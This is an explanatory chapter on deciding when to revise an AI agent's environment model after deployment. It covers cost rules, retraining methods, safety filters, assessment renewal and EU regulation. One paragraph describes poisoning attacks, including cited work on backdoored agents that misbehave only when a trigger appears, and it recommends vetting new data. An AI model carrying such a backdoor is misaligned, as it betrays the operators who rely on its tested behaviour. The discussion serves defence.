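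Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of 428 features had shifted (p < 0.001) between the first and second halves of a public dataset of 590,000 transactions, but the shift did not consistently make a fraud classifier worse. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. A change in the price of studio flats would be real and easy to detect, but retraining the agency's price model would hardly improve the answers those customers get.

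### Four questions

Before revising an environment model, a team should ask whether the discrepancy is real, whether it will last, whether it changes the assessment's conclusion, and whether revision is better than the alternatives.

A changed grader or a logging fault can look like a changed environment, so diagnosis comes before revision. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the apparent change is a corrupted data feed, retraining fits the model to the corruption.

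A real change may also be over before a revision takes effect. If the accounting system is down until Friday, a revision that takes two weeks will describe conditions that no longer exist. If such outages recur, the revision should add their frequency to the model instead of marking the system as always down.

The team can check whether a change affects the conclusion by putting the new value into the old calculation. If the claim is that the agent mishandles at most 2% of invoices, a rise from 1.0% to 1.3% doesn't overturn it. But a change that barely affects the averages can overturn a claim that depends on it. Suppose one in 500 lookups times out and retries fail independently at the same rate. A lookup and its retry then both fail once in 250,000 lookups. If the time-outs start to come in bursts, so that half of all retries fail too, both fail once in 1,000 lookups. That is 250 times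 as often, even though the share of first attempts that time out hasn't changed.

The alternatives to revision include repairing the tool, rolling back an update, sending more invoices to a person, and waiting for more data. If an update broke the "unpaid" filter, fixing the filter is usually better than revising the environment model to account for the fault.

### From evidence to a probability

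To weigh these options, the team needs the probability that a harmful change has occurred. It starts with a prior, which can come from its own history. If one month in 20 has brought such a change, the prior is 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. The team multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new data if the change has occurred divided by the probability of the same data if it hasn't. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds become 100 to 95, and the probability is about 51%.

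The probability depends heavily on the prior. The same evidence gives a probability of 17% if the prior is 1%, and 90% if the prior is 30%. A prior of 30% might be reasonable just after a major update to the accounting system.

The sceptic's wealth in the betting example is an e-value, and it is exactly the likelihood ratio between failure rates of 2% and 6% if the email agent's rate must be one of those two. Other e-values may not be likelihood ratios, because an e-value only has to average at most 1 when nothing has changed. A lottery ticket that pays 20 euros with probability 1/20, and otherwise nothing, meets this condition. But it wins equally often whether or not the environment has changed, so a win has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of a change stays at 5%.

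A low e-value doesn't prove that the rate is unchanged, since an e-value that tests for a rise to 6% also tends to fall if the rate has risen only to 3.5%. An e-detector adds up e-values started at each run, so its total isn't a likelihood ratio.

To calculate a likelihood ratio, the team has to assign a probability to each possible new failure rate and use those probabilities to weight the average of the ratios. If it considers 3%, 6% and 12% equally likely after a change, an e-process that gives the three rates equal weight produces the correct likelihood ratio, provided the old rate was exactly 2% and the runs are independent. The false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on these weights being right or on the prior probability of a change. A team can therefore use an e-process to raise the alarm, then use the probability that the failure rate has changed to decide how to respond.

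### A cost rule

Let P be the probability of a harmful change that will last, L the excess loss per day if there is one, D the number of days of excess loss that revising now would save, and C the cost of the revision, including staff time and new tests. Revising is worthwhile if

P × L × D > C

Suppose a change would cost the company €200 a day until the model is revised. The next scheduled revision takes effect in 30 days and an immediate one would take five, so revising now would avoid 25 days of losses. If the immediate revision costs €2,000, the threshold for P, the probability that the change has occurred, is 2,000 / (200 × 25) = 40%. With a prior of 5%, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 13 to reach that threshold.

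A probability of 51% is enough if any change is sure to last, because the expected saving is about €2,560. If there is only a 70% chance that it will last, P falls to 36%, the expected saving is about €1,800, and the team should not revise yet. The threshold also depends on the other quantities:

| Change to the example | Threshold for P |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The revision takes 15 days instead of 5 | 67% |
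| The revision removes only 70% of the excess loss | 57% |
| The change also creates a daily 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €500,000 | 11% |

If the revision takes more than 20 days, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the team should wait for the scheduled revision even if it is certain of the change.

The rule compares revising now with waiting for the scheduled date, but there is a third option, which is to collect more evidence first. Waiting w days costs P × L × w on average, and it saves the cost of an unnecessary revision with probability 1 − P. If the team will know for certain after w days, waiting is therefore better when

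w < C(1 − P) / (P × L)

At P = 51%, this is 9.5 days. So the team should wait if another week of invoices would settle the question, even though P has passed the threshold.

The team has less time to wait when the harm could be irreversible. In the last row of the table, the possible €500,000 payment adds an average of €500 a day to the loss, which reduces the limit on waiting from 9.5 days to less than three. If one such payment would ruin the company, the average also understates the harm. In that case, the team should set a maximum probability for the event and restrict the agent as soon as the probability may have exceeded it, regardless of the cost rule's result.

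Teams seldom know costs exactly. If the daily loss is equally likely to be €50 or €350, regardless of the evidence for a change, the team should use the mean of €200, which keeps the threshold at 40%. Averaging the thresholds for the two cases, 160% and 23%, would give 91%, which is too high. Here it would be worth finding out the loss first, because at €50 a day revision doesn't pay even when the change is certain.

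### CARA: a threshold learned from the past

Researchers have mostly studied this decision for predictors, which are models that give one answer per input. The question is when to retrain the predictor on newer data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis developed a method called CARA, which compares the cost of retraining with a "staleness cost". For a single query q, the staleness cost of the current model M is

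ψ(q) = (1/|D|) Σ sim(q, x) × ℓ(M, x, y)

The sum runs over the labelled records (x, y) in the newest batch of data, D. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model gets a record wrong and 0 otherwise, and sim is close to 1 for records similar to the query. Errors on studio flats therefore add little to the cost of a query about a mansion. CARA adds up this cost over all current queries and subtracts the same quantity computed on the model's training data, so queries that were always difficult don't count as a reason to retrain.

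The user specifies how many wrong answers would be as bad as retraining once. For example, if training takes five seconds and the user considers it as bad as 150 wrong answers, each second of training counts as 30 wrong answers.

CARA has three variants. One retrains when the staleness cost of the current batch passes a threshold, another when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at fixed intervals. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have minimized cost in an initial period of 25 batches. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested them on three synthetic datasets and three real ones, over a range of retraining costs. The table shows how much each method's cost on the real data exceeded, on average, that of the best schedule in hindsight.

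| Method | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, accumulated cost | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, fixed interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Retrain if the current batch's staleness exceeds the retraining cost | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Retrain after an ADWIN alarm | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Retrain after a DDM alarm | 157% | 100% | 57% |

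The two drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM, can't account for the retraining cost. On the electricity data, ADWIN triggered 20 retrainings on average, while the best schedule had 2.4. The simple rule in the fourth row did surprisingly well on the real data, although it ignores every later batch that a new model would improve. It did much worse on a synthetic dataset with gradual change, where its total cost was 185% higher than the best schedule's, compared with 46% higher for CARA's threshold variant. When change is gradual, no single batch may be bad enough to justify retraining, even if the total loss is large.

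The fixed interval had the lowest cost on flight delays and on a synthetic dataset with regular changes. When the synthetic data kept changing but the queries stayed in one place, the fixed interval's extra cost rose to 105%, compared with 16% for the threshold variant.

These scores favour CARA somewhat because they use its own measure of staleness. On the forest cover data, retraining after ADWIN alarms gave 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for CARA's threshold variant. A user who cares more about accuracy than about the number of retrainings might prefer ADWIN there.

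### UPF: forecasting how models will perform

CARA doesn't adjust its threshold as new data arrive. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead forecast the error rates of the current model and of models that don't exist yet. Their method, UPF, minimises

α × (number of retrainings) + Σₜ (error rate in period t)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. A small regression model predicts each error rate from the time of training, the time of use, the gap between them and a summary of the distribution shift. At each step, UPF compares the 95th percentile of the total future cost if it retrains with the same percentile if it keeps the current model, and chooses the lower one.

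The comparison used five real datasets, including flight delays, fake reviews and wildlife photographs, and two synthetic ones. The baselines were CARA's three variants and three drift detectors, each at significance levels of 5% and 50%. UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, by margins from about 0.1% on the reviews to 18% on the photographs. On flight delays, CARA's threshold variant had a slightly lower cost.

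The electricity results show how the methods respond to the price of retraining:

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN at the 5% level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN behaves the same at both retraining costs, so it costs less than CARA when retraining is cheap and more when retraining is expensive. A different significance level might help, but Regol and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance which level suits a given retraining cost.

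Using the more cautious 95th percentile instead of the median also reduced UPF's cost on five of six datasets, though by at most about 4%. On the one dataset used to test wrong values of α, the cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far from the true value.

Regol and colleagues also derive a quick test of whether to consider retraining at all. If training one period later never changes the error rate by more than δ, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/δ) retrainings. With T = 8, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.93, so the team should not retrain. The test is loose, because a single retraining in this example could save at most 0.2 and so wouldn't be worthwhile even at α = 0.3, where the formula allows two retrainings.

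### Retraining under a fixed budget

Dasari compared policies that retrained a model at fixed intervals, when the recent error rate passed a threshold, after an alarm from the drift detector ADWIN, or never. Each policy had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model came into use only after a delay. The study covered 3,933 runs on synthetic data and on data about network attacks and loan defaults.

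The choice of retraining policy hardly mattered if the model, a simple linear classifier, was also updated slightly after every record. None of 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically important difference, and never retraining did as well as any other policy. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, the differences were large. The table shows accuracy after the change.

| Data | Fixed interval | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never |
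|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, sudden change | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Synthetic, gradual change | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Synthetic, alternating conditions | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| Network attacks | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

The error threshold often used up its budget on noise before the change, as happened when a program's checks called the agent too early and used up its only repair. ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget when the change was gradual. Reacting to alarms did better only when conditions alternated, and that advantage was not statistically significant.

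With a deployment delay of 520 records and retraining scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped because the previous one was still under way. But after a sudden change, the same delay raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, because it prevented the policy from using up its retrainings early.

The study's design favours retraining at fixed intervals. It gives unspent retrainings no value, so a policy that retrains less gets no credit for the money it saves. The change also always came halfway through, when a fixed schedule still had about half its retraining budget left. The results are good evidence against using poorly calibrated alarms to time retraining when the budget is small, but they don't show that regular retraining is worth the money.

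### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

Sadeghian and colleagues assign a penalty to each action. Their framework, RAR, retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels for the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of change but these conditions aren't all met, RAR alerts a person and keeps the old model. A new model first handles a fifth of the inputs and then all of them, and RAR restores the old one if the new one does worse.

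One study compared RAR with six other policies on eight real data streams and five with artificial changes. It set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of a retraining, and that of a rollback at 20%. When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, the highest-scoring policy on each stream was either to retrain every 2,700 records or to retrain after every ADWIN alarm. The fixed interval scored highest on seven of the 13 streams, including one of insect recordings with recurring changes. Dasari found that fixed intervals worked poorly for recurring changes, but tested them under a budget too tight to keep up with the changes.

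When retraining was weighted more heavily against wrong predictions, RAR beat all three alternatives (retraining at fixed intervals, ADWIN-triggered retraining and never retraining) on four streams, but only within a range of weights. On forest cover, that range was from 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. Below it, retraining more often was better, and above it, never retraining was better.

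One competing policy used almost the same cost rule as above. After an alarm, it retrained only if

Δ × H ≥ ρ

where Δ is the drop in accuracy, H the expected number of records until the next alarm, and ρ the cost of retraining in wrong predictions. This is the cost rule with P set to 1. At ρ = 1 and ρ = 10, it beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams. At ρ = 1,000, it lost badly on forest cover because it had almost stopped retraining, and its accuracy fell to 42.5%.

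The likely cause is H, which the policy estimated from the average time between past alarms, with a minimum of 2,700 records. At that minimum, accuracy would have to fall by 37 percentage points to justify retraining, but the stream has 581,000 records, so a better model might have been useful for much longer. The days saved, D, can be similarly hard to estimate for an environment model, and a wrong value can do as much damage as a wrong probability.

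RAR's safeguards also hurt its score. Removing the trial stage, and with it the rollbacks, improved the score on 11 of 13 streams at ρ = 1, because the trials had rejected many models that would have helped. RAR also scored worse than ordinary retraining on the corrupted data that had motivated the rollbacks. But it retrained much less often before a change had occurred, such as twice instead of 17 times on one stream with a sudden change. The score counts every wrong prediction equally, so a trial that prevents a disastrous release gets no extra credit.

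### From predictors to agents

The cost rule and the warning about delay both apply to agents. RAR needs about 6,400 records to complete a cycle of detection, labelling, retraining and trial, and it did best where changes were further apart than that. The invoice agent would take 13 weeks to handle that many invoices, so a team that copied the procedure might finish each revision after the next change had begun.

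All four studies also assume that the predictor's answer doesn't affect the next record and that retraining repairs the model directly. These assumptions fit agents less well. People may react to an agent, as the fraudsters did, so a revision can save fewer days than a team would estimate from past outside changes. Revising an environment model also doesn't help the agent until the team uses the new model to change the agent's settings, tools or training.

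Delayed labels are another obstacle. Dasari's policies received the correct label immediately after each prediction, whereas the invoice team may wait 60 days. UPF learns from how several earlier models performed on later data, using seven periods' worth in the main experiments. A team that has released only two versions of its agent has little data for fitting a forecast, unless it runs old versions on newer invoices in a simulator.

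Constant small updates worked best in Dasari's study, but they are the hardest to reconcile with a safety assessment because the agent in use soon differs from the one the team tested. Revising on a fixed schedule is easier to adopt, and a reasonable policy for agents is to add extra revisions when the cost rule justifies them. Dasari suggests such combinations for predictors but did not test them.

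### More caution without revision

A team can also leave the model as it is and make the agent more careful. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, do this for robots with a safety filter, a program that replaces a proposed action with a safer one when the predicted result looks dangerous. The filter relies on a world model and on a value function V, which estimates how safe each predicted state is. If the world model is wrong, V may be too optimistic. Their filter therefore adjusts its caution at every step:

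1. It measures the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state inferred from the latest camera images.
2. It draws a sphere around the next predicted state. The radius depends on past errors, and it tends to grow when errors exceed it in more than a chosen share of steps, 20% in the experiments, and to shrink otherwise.
3. It searches the sphere for the state with the lowest V.
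4. If that value is at or below a threshold, a fallback policy takes over from the robot's usual one.

At the start of a run, when there are few errors to learn from, the radius is at its maximum.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. This filter had the fewest failures when the world model made only its ordinary errors. When Cao and Bansal introduced timing errors, it had the highest success rate. A competing filter that avoids unfamiliar states had fewer failures in that test, but it often stalled. A real arm also replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the next best method.

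The paper's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. With the settings for the real arm and a run of 150 steps, it guarantees with at least 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of steps. This guarantee is weak, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which the filter's own interventions can make false. The filter also relies on the old value function to decide which nearby states are dangerous, so it can miss a danger if that function rates every state within the radius as safe.

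For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be to send more payments to a person for review as prediction errors grow. Suppose this extra review costs €30 a day and would prevent €160 of the €200 daily loss. It pays once P exceeds 19%, well below the 40% needed for revision. At P = 51%, the expected cost over the 25 days is about €1,260 with extra review, €2,000 with an immediate revision and €2,560 with neither. Even if the change were certain, extra review until the scheduled revision would cost €1,750, which is still less than revising now. But the cost of extra review grows every day, so if the change were certain and revising now would save more than 29 days of losses instead of 25, revising now would be cheaper.

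## Revising the model and renewing the assessment

A team that decides to revise its environment model can re-estimate the parameters, add structure such as a new variable or a second operating state, or replace the model. A more extensive revision can correct more errors, but it needs more data and leaves less of the earlier assessment valid.

### How deep to revise

The pattern of failed predictive checks gives a first indication.

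| Failed checks | Likely revision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only averages fail, and they pass after refitting | Re-estimate parameters | Lookups fail independently, but 8 times a day instead of 5 |
| Spread, number of zeros or order in time fails even after refitting | Add structure | Failures come in outages |
| Many checks still fail with added structure, or the model has no place for what the agent now observes | Replace the model | The company moves to a different accounting system |

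Re-estimation is enough only if some setting of the parameters reproduces the new data. The team can test this by refitting the old model to half of the new records and checking it on the other half. Refitting doesn't help with the earlier week of 0, 0, 14, 0, 1, 0 and 20 failed lookups, because no single Poisson rate produces such bursts.

The team could instead model each day as either calm or having an outage. From that week's data, it would estimate about 0.2 failures on a calm day and 17 on an outage day. But two outage days out of seven give only a very rough estimate of how common outages are, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 71%. A negative binomial distribution, which is like a Poisson distribution with extra variance, has fewer parameters and might fit the daily counts almost as well. However, it doesn't represent outages, so it can't be used to calculate how often a lookup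 and its retry fail together. If the safety claim depends on retries, the outage model is worth the extra weeks of data collection it requires.

Failed checks don't identify the fault with certainty. *Calibration, Not Compilation* tested simple rules for guessing the fault from the failed checks, such as inferring a missing time structure when successive values are correlated. The first guess was right for 61% of 176 detected faults of seven kinds, and one of the first two guesses was right for 77%. Most mistakes involved data more spread out than predicted, which can result from a wrong distribution, too narrow a range for a parameter, or a prior that conflicts with the data.

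### How much old data to keep

When an environment changes, old data become outdated only for the part that changed. If an update altered the accounting system's responses, the team can still use last year's invoices to model which invoices arrive, and needs to discard only the recorded responses.

For the part that did change, old records reduce random error but pull the estimate towards the old conditions. Suppose the failure rate has shifted by δ, and the team has n_old records from before the change and n_new from after it. Pooling all of them gives a smaller mean squared error than using only the new ones if

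|δ| < σ √(1/n_old + 1/n_new)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome, which this formula treats as equal in both periods. With 2,000 old invoices, 500 new ones and a failure rate near 1%, the limit is about half a percentage point. If the true shift is 0.2 points, pooling gives a typical error of 0.25 points, against 0.44 with the new records alone. If the shift is a full point, pooling gives 0.82 and the new records alone still give 0.44. A team that is unsure can give the old records a reduced weight, and reduce it further as new records arrive.

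### Forgetting in a world model

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tested this choice on an agent that keeps learning. The agent used DreamerV3, which trains its world model on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. After the environment changes suddenly, most of the buffer still describes the old environment.

The detector is a form of CUSUM. Every 100 frames, it compares the world model's prediction loss with the previous 100 or so values and expresses the difference in standard deviations, zₜ. It then updates

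Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds 8. If the loss jumps by four standard deviations and stays there, the alarm comes at the third value. The moving baseline prevents false alarms while the agent is still learning, but it would also absorb slow wear in a motor.

After an alarm, the method cuts the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000. These are still mostly from before the change, and new experience replaces them over roughly the next 10,000 frames. The agent keeps its policy and its encoder, the network that turns observations into an internal state. Yang reasons that the change affects how states evolve but not how observations correspond to states.

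Yang trained one agent to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved its motors' strength, and compared three responses: continuing to train with the full buffer, restarting the part of the world model that predicts dynamics, and discarding old data. The table shows the average reward per episode over three runs.

| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Restart the dynamics model | Discard old data |
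|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors at half strength | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding data gave the fastest recovery. Restarting the model caught up later, and Yang treats the remaining difference as a tie. Neither method restored the reward of about 900 that the agent earned before the change.

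In these comparisons, the response began at the known moment of the change. Yang also let the detector trigger the response when gravity doubled. In all three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarm, and the agent recovered to the same level. This result is encouraging, but three runs are too few to establish a false alarm rate. All runs also used one task and started from the same trained agent, and Yang did not compare the method with a buffer that merely favours recent data.

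When gravity rose by only half, discarding old data hurt performance. The agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. An alarm alone is therefore a poor reason to delete data, and the size of the change should influence how much to discard.

### Anomalies, returning conditions and attackers

A revised model can fit a short-lived anomaly, such as a week of outages during a migration. Keeping the old model and setting a date to review the revised one make such a mistake easy to reverse.

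Conditions can also recur. An agent that forgets the month-end rush each time it ends will be unprepared for the next one. For recurring conditions, it is better to archive old data than to delete them, and to store a separate set of parameters for each condition. Yang cites an older method of this kind, which switches between several dynamics models, but tested only the restart and never returned gravity to normal, so the experiment can't show how much forgetting hurts performance when old conditions return.

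The most serious risk is that somebody supplies new data to manipulate the model. A fraudster could send dozens of small, correct invoices from a new account until the model treats the account as ordinary, and then send a large false one. *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), recommends holding new experience in a separate, versioned buffer until the team has checked its source, timestamps and consistency. It warns against simply removing outliers, because records of rare but genuine hazards are among the most valuable. It also cites work in which poisoned training data left an agent's ordinary reward intact and changed its behaviour only when a trigger appeared, so good average performance after an update doesn't rule out an attack.

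Records of interventions need labels too. If a person stopped a wrong payment and the log shows only that nothing bad happened, the revised model may learn that such payments are safe.

### Checking the revision on unused data

The team should test a revised model, like the original, on records that influenced neither its structure nor its parameters. Records that arrive after the team has finalized the revision are best, because they also show whether the shift has lasted. If the team expects the old conditions to return, it should also include records from those conditions in the test.

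A check becomes less reliable as the team tries more candidate models against it. If each wrong model has a 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent wrong models will pass. The team can use one set of records to choose among candidates, but it then needs another set for the final check.

This matters more now that language models can produce candidates easily. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, nine language models wrote statistical programs from neutral descriptions of a task. Among the programs that ran, the share that were misspecified ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o mini, and ordinary software tests detected none of the misspecified programs. Seven of the more capable models then tried to repair 98 of the faulty programs using different kinds of feedback.

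| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Predictive checks and other statistical diagnostics | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for statistical modelling | 63% |
| None | 46% |
| A report that all software tests had passed | 36% |

The diagnostics identified which aspect of the data didn't fit, such as the spread, but included no suggested fix. The last row shows a risk for any team that tests its simulator like ordinary software. When a faulty program passed an irrelevant test, the models were less likely to change it.

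In a separate test, GPT-5.5 repaired 83% of the planted faults that weren't visible in the code, both with the diagnostics and with no feedback. Stronger models may therefore need less guidance, but the team still needs a way to check which repairs worked. The study checked them against a known correct program, which a team revising an environment model doesn't have. The diagnostics detected 88% of planted faults when they could use the correct program and 62% to 78% when they couldn't.

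The programs were also small, standard models. An environment model has to predict what happens when the agent acts differently, and predictive checks can miss errors in those predictions. Suppose lookups are slow at the end of the month. The cause may be heavy use by the agent or reports that the accounting department runs then. Models based on either explanation can fit the same log equally well, yet make different predictions about whether spreading out the agent's lookups would help. An AI-written revision could pass every check and still be wrong about this, and only an experiment would show whether it was.

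### Why a successful revision doesn't renew the assessment

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes three activities after release. Monitoring detects a mismatch, adaptation changes the model or the agent, and assurance renewal determines whether an earlier safety claim still applies to the changed system. Most research covers the first two, and Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence on automatically re-certifying continuously updated systems.

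Adaptation counts as successful if predictions or average performance improve, but both can improve while safety gets worse. Suppose the old agent failed on 20 of 2,000 invoices, always by sending a correct invoice to a person unnecessarily. The adapted agent fails on 16, but four of those are payments to the wrong account. Yang's results have the same limitation because they show how much reward the walking figure earned but not how often it fell.

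Other safeguards may depend on the part that changed. Wang and colleagues note that a new encoder can invalidate the calibration of everything that uses its internal states, a new dynamics model can make a safety filter's error margins too small, and a changed cost function can rank a dangerous plan above a safe one.

Renewing the assessment can take longer than revising the agent. To show with 95% confidence that the agent pays a wrong account in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, the team needs about 3,000 runs without such a payment, which is six weeks of the agent's normal work. If the team revises the agent every month and restarts the count each time, it will never have enough runs of the current version to support the claim.

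### Which evidence survives

A change often doesn't require restarting the whole assessment. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes a register that lists which components each piece of evidence depends on and how strongly. Evaluators can then use the register to look up which evidence a change affects and how strongly.

| Size of the change | If the evidence depends critically on the component | If the component is relevant | If the component is peripheral |
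|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission to operate until a deadline, but it cannot support extending the agent's powers. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supports goes back to "unresolved".

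For the invoice agent, the register might contain three tests: the agent's decisions on 2,000 test invoices, simulated runs with lookup failures, and a check that the payment server rejects amounts above its limit. A major update to the accounting system invalidates the simulated runs, because they depend on how that system responds. The team also has to repeat the invoice test if it uses recorded lookups. The payment server test remains valid, because the server enforces its limit whatever the agent or the accounting system does. Controls outside the agent therefore reduce the work of renewing an assessment.

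The scheme depends on people declaring the right dependencies. Under *R-BED*'s rules, a record that declares none needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, but a record that omits one will wrongly appear unaffected when that dependency changes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists changes that are easy to overlook, including redesigned screens, new permission prompts and altered tool interfaces. Small patches can also add up to a large change, and *R-BED* leaves organisations to set their own limit for this. Its worked example is an invented refund agent, so nobody yet knows whether the register would work for a large system.

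When the team revises the environment model but not the agent, the old test results, such as 20 failures on 2,000 invoices, remain true as records. Any conclusion the team calculated with the old model, such as a bound on failures per year, does change, and recalculating it may take an afternoon.

### Shadow and limited deployment

Wang and colleagues recommend releasing a revised system in stages. The system must first pass a fixed set of normal and difficult scenarios. It then runs in shadow deployment, where it receives real inputs but nobody carries out its decisions, or in a canary deployment, where it handles a small share of the work. Bad results at either stage should trigger a response agreed in advance, such as returning to the old version or restricting what the system may do.

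Shadow deployment reduces the work of comparing an old agent with a new one. If the old and new invoice agents disagree on 3% of invoices, reviewers can compare their failure rates by checking about 15 invoices a week instead of 500, because wherever the agents make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong. Checking only the disagreements misses the errors both agents make, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the invoices on which the agents agree. Reviewers also can't use shadow deployment to learn how suppliers would react to the new agent.

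A canary deployment tests the new agent on a small share of live work, but it produces little data. At 5% of the inbox, the agent handles about 100 invoices in four weeks. Suppose the team rejects it after three failures. An agent that fails on 3% of invoices would then be rejected 58% of the time, and one that fails on 1% would be rejected 8% of the time. Such a trial mainly limits the damage from a bad revision. *R-BED* likewise uses a pilot on 5% of tickets to limit the scale in its example, and relies on separate server controls to prevent refunds above the limit.

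### Safety cases after release

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable models should write safety cases, as operators of nuclear plants and railways already do. They wanted developers to specify in each case which later changes it covers and which require an update. Their sketch of a case includes a margin for one year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and the developer needs a new case once that margin is used up.

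Buhl and colleagues also said that developers should keep checking the numbers in the case after release. If the case relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate. They suggested updating the case at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) or a significant enhancement. But they listed as an open question how to account for enhancements after release in arguments based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities. They also gave no rule for deciding how much of the case to redo.

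*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for systems that keep changing, in which the developer argues that each version is as safe as the one before. This takes less work than writing a new safety argument each time, but small declines can accumulate. If each version's failure rate on invoices may be up to 0.2 percentage points higher than the last version's, ten revisions could raise the rate from 1% to 3% without breaking the rule. Also comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

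*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls for explicit expiry conditions, which specify what kinds of change invalidate a claim, which warning signs count, and what the developer must then test again. *R-BED*'s register is one way to record these conditions. There is still no general method for adjusting a claim as deployment evidence comes in. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes developing one as essential for certifying systems that change after release.

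Agents also make a safety case harder for people to maintain. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes at a pace people can manage. An agent's prompts, tools and code may change weekly, and another AI system may have selected or summarised the evidence. The grader and the summariser then belong in the register of dependencies too.

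### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring and reassessment. In the European Commission's current text, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a documented plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether the system still complies. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an agent that only pays invoices would probably not qualify as high-risk. The article sets no statistical threshold. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

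*Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". (The Commission's online text of this article doesn't yet include amendments made in 2026.) *Recital 128* explains that a substantial modification is either a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning are excepted if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The exception probably covers planned re-estimation within stated limits, but probably not an unforeseen new structure.

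On this wording, a change in the environment requires a new conformity assessment only if the provider finds through monitoring that the unchanged system no longer complies.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, which Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, lists as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But this monitoring is supposed to check compliance with requirements that don't apply yet, so it is unclear how much providers must do in the meantime.

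The regulation may also discourage revision. For most high-risk systems released before the new dates, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore avoid the requirements by leaving an outdated system as it is. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers of models with systemic risk who follow it run lighter evaluations at set trigger points, monitor the model after release, and repeat the full risk assessment before updating their report to the regulator. The Code also calls for a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days after the incident is resolved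 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework that developers can adapt, with sections on monitoring after release and updating model reports.

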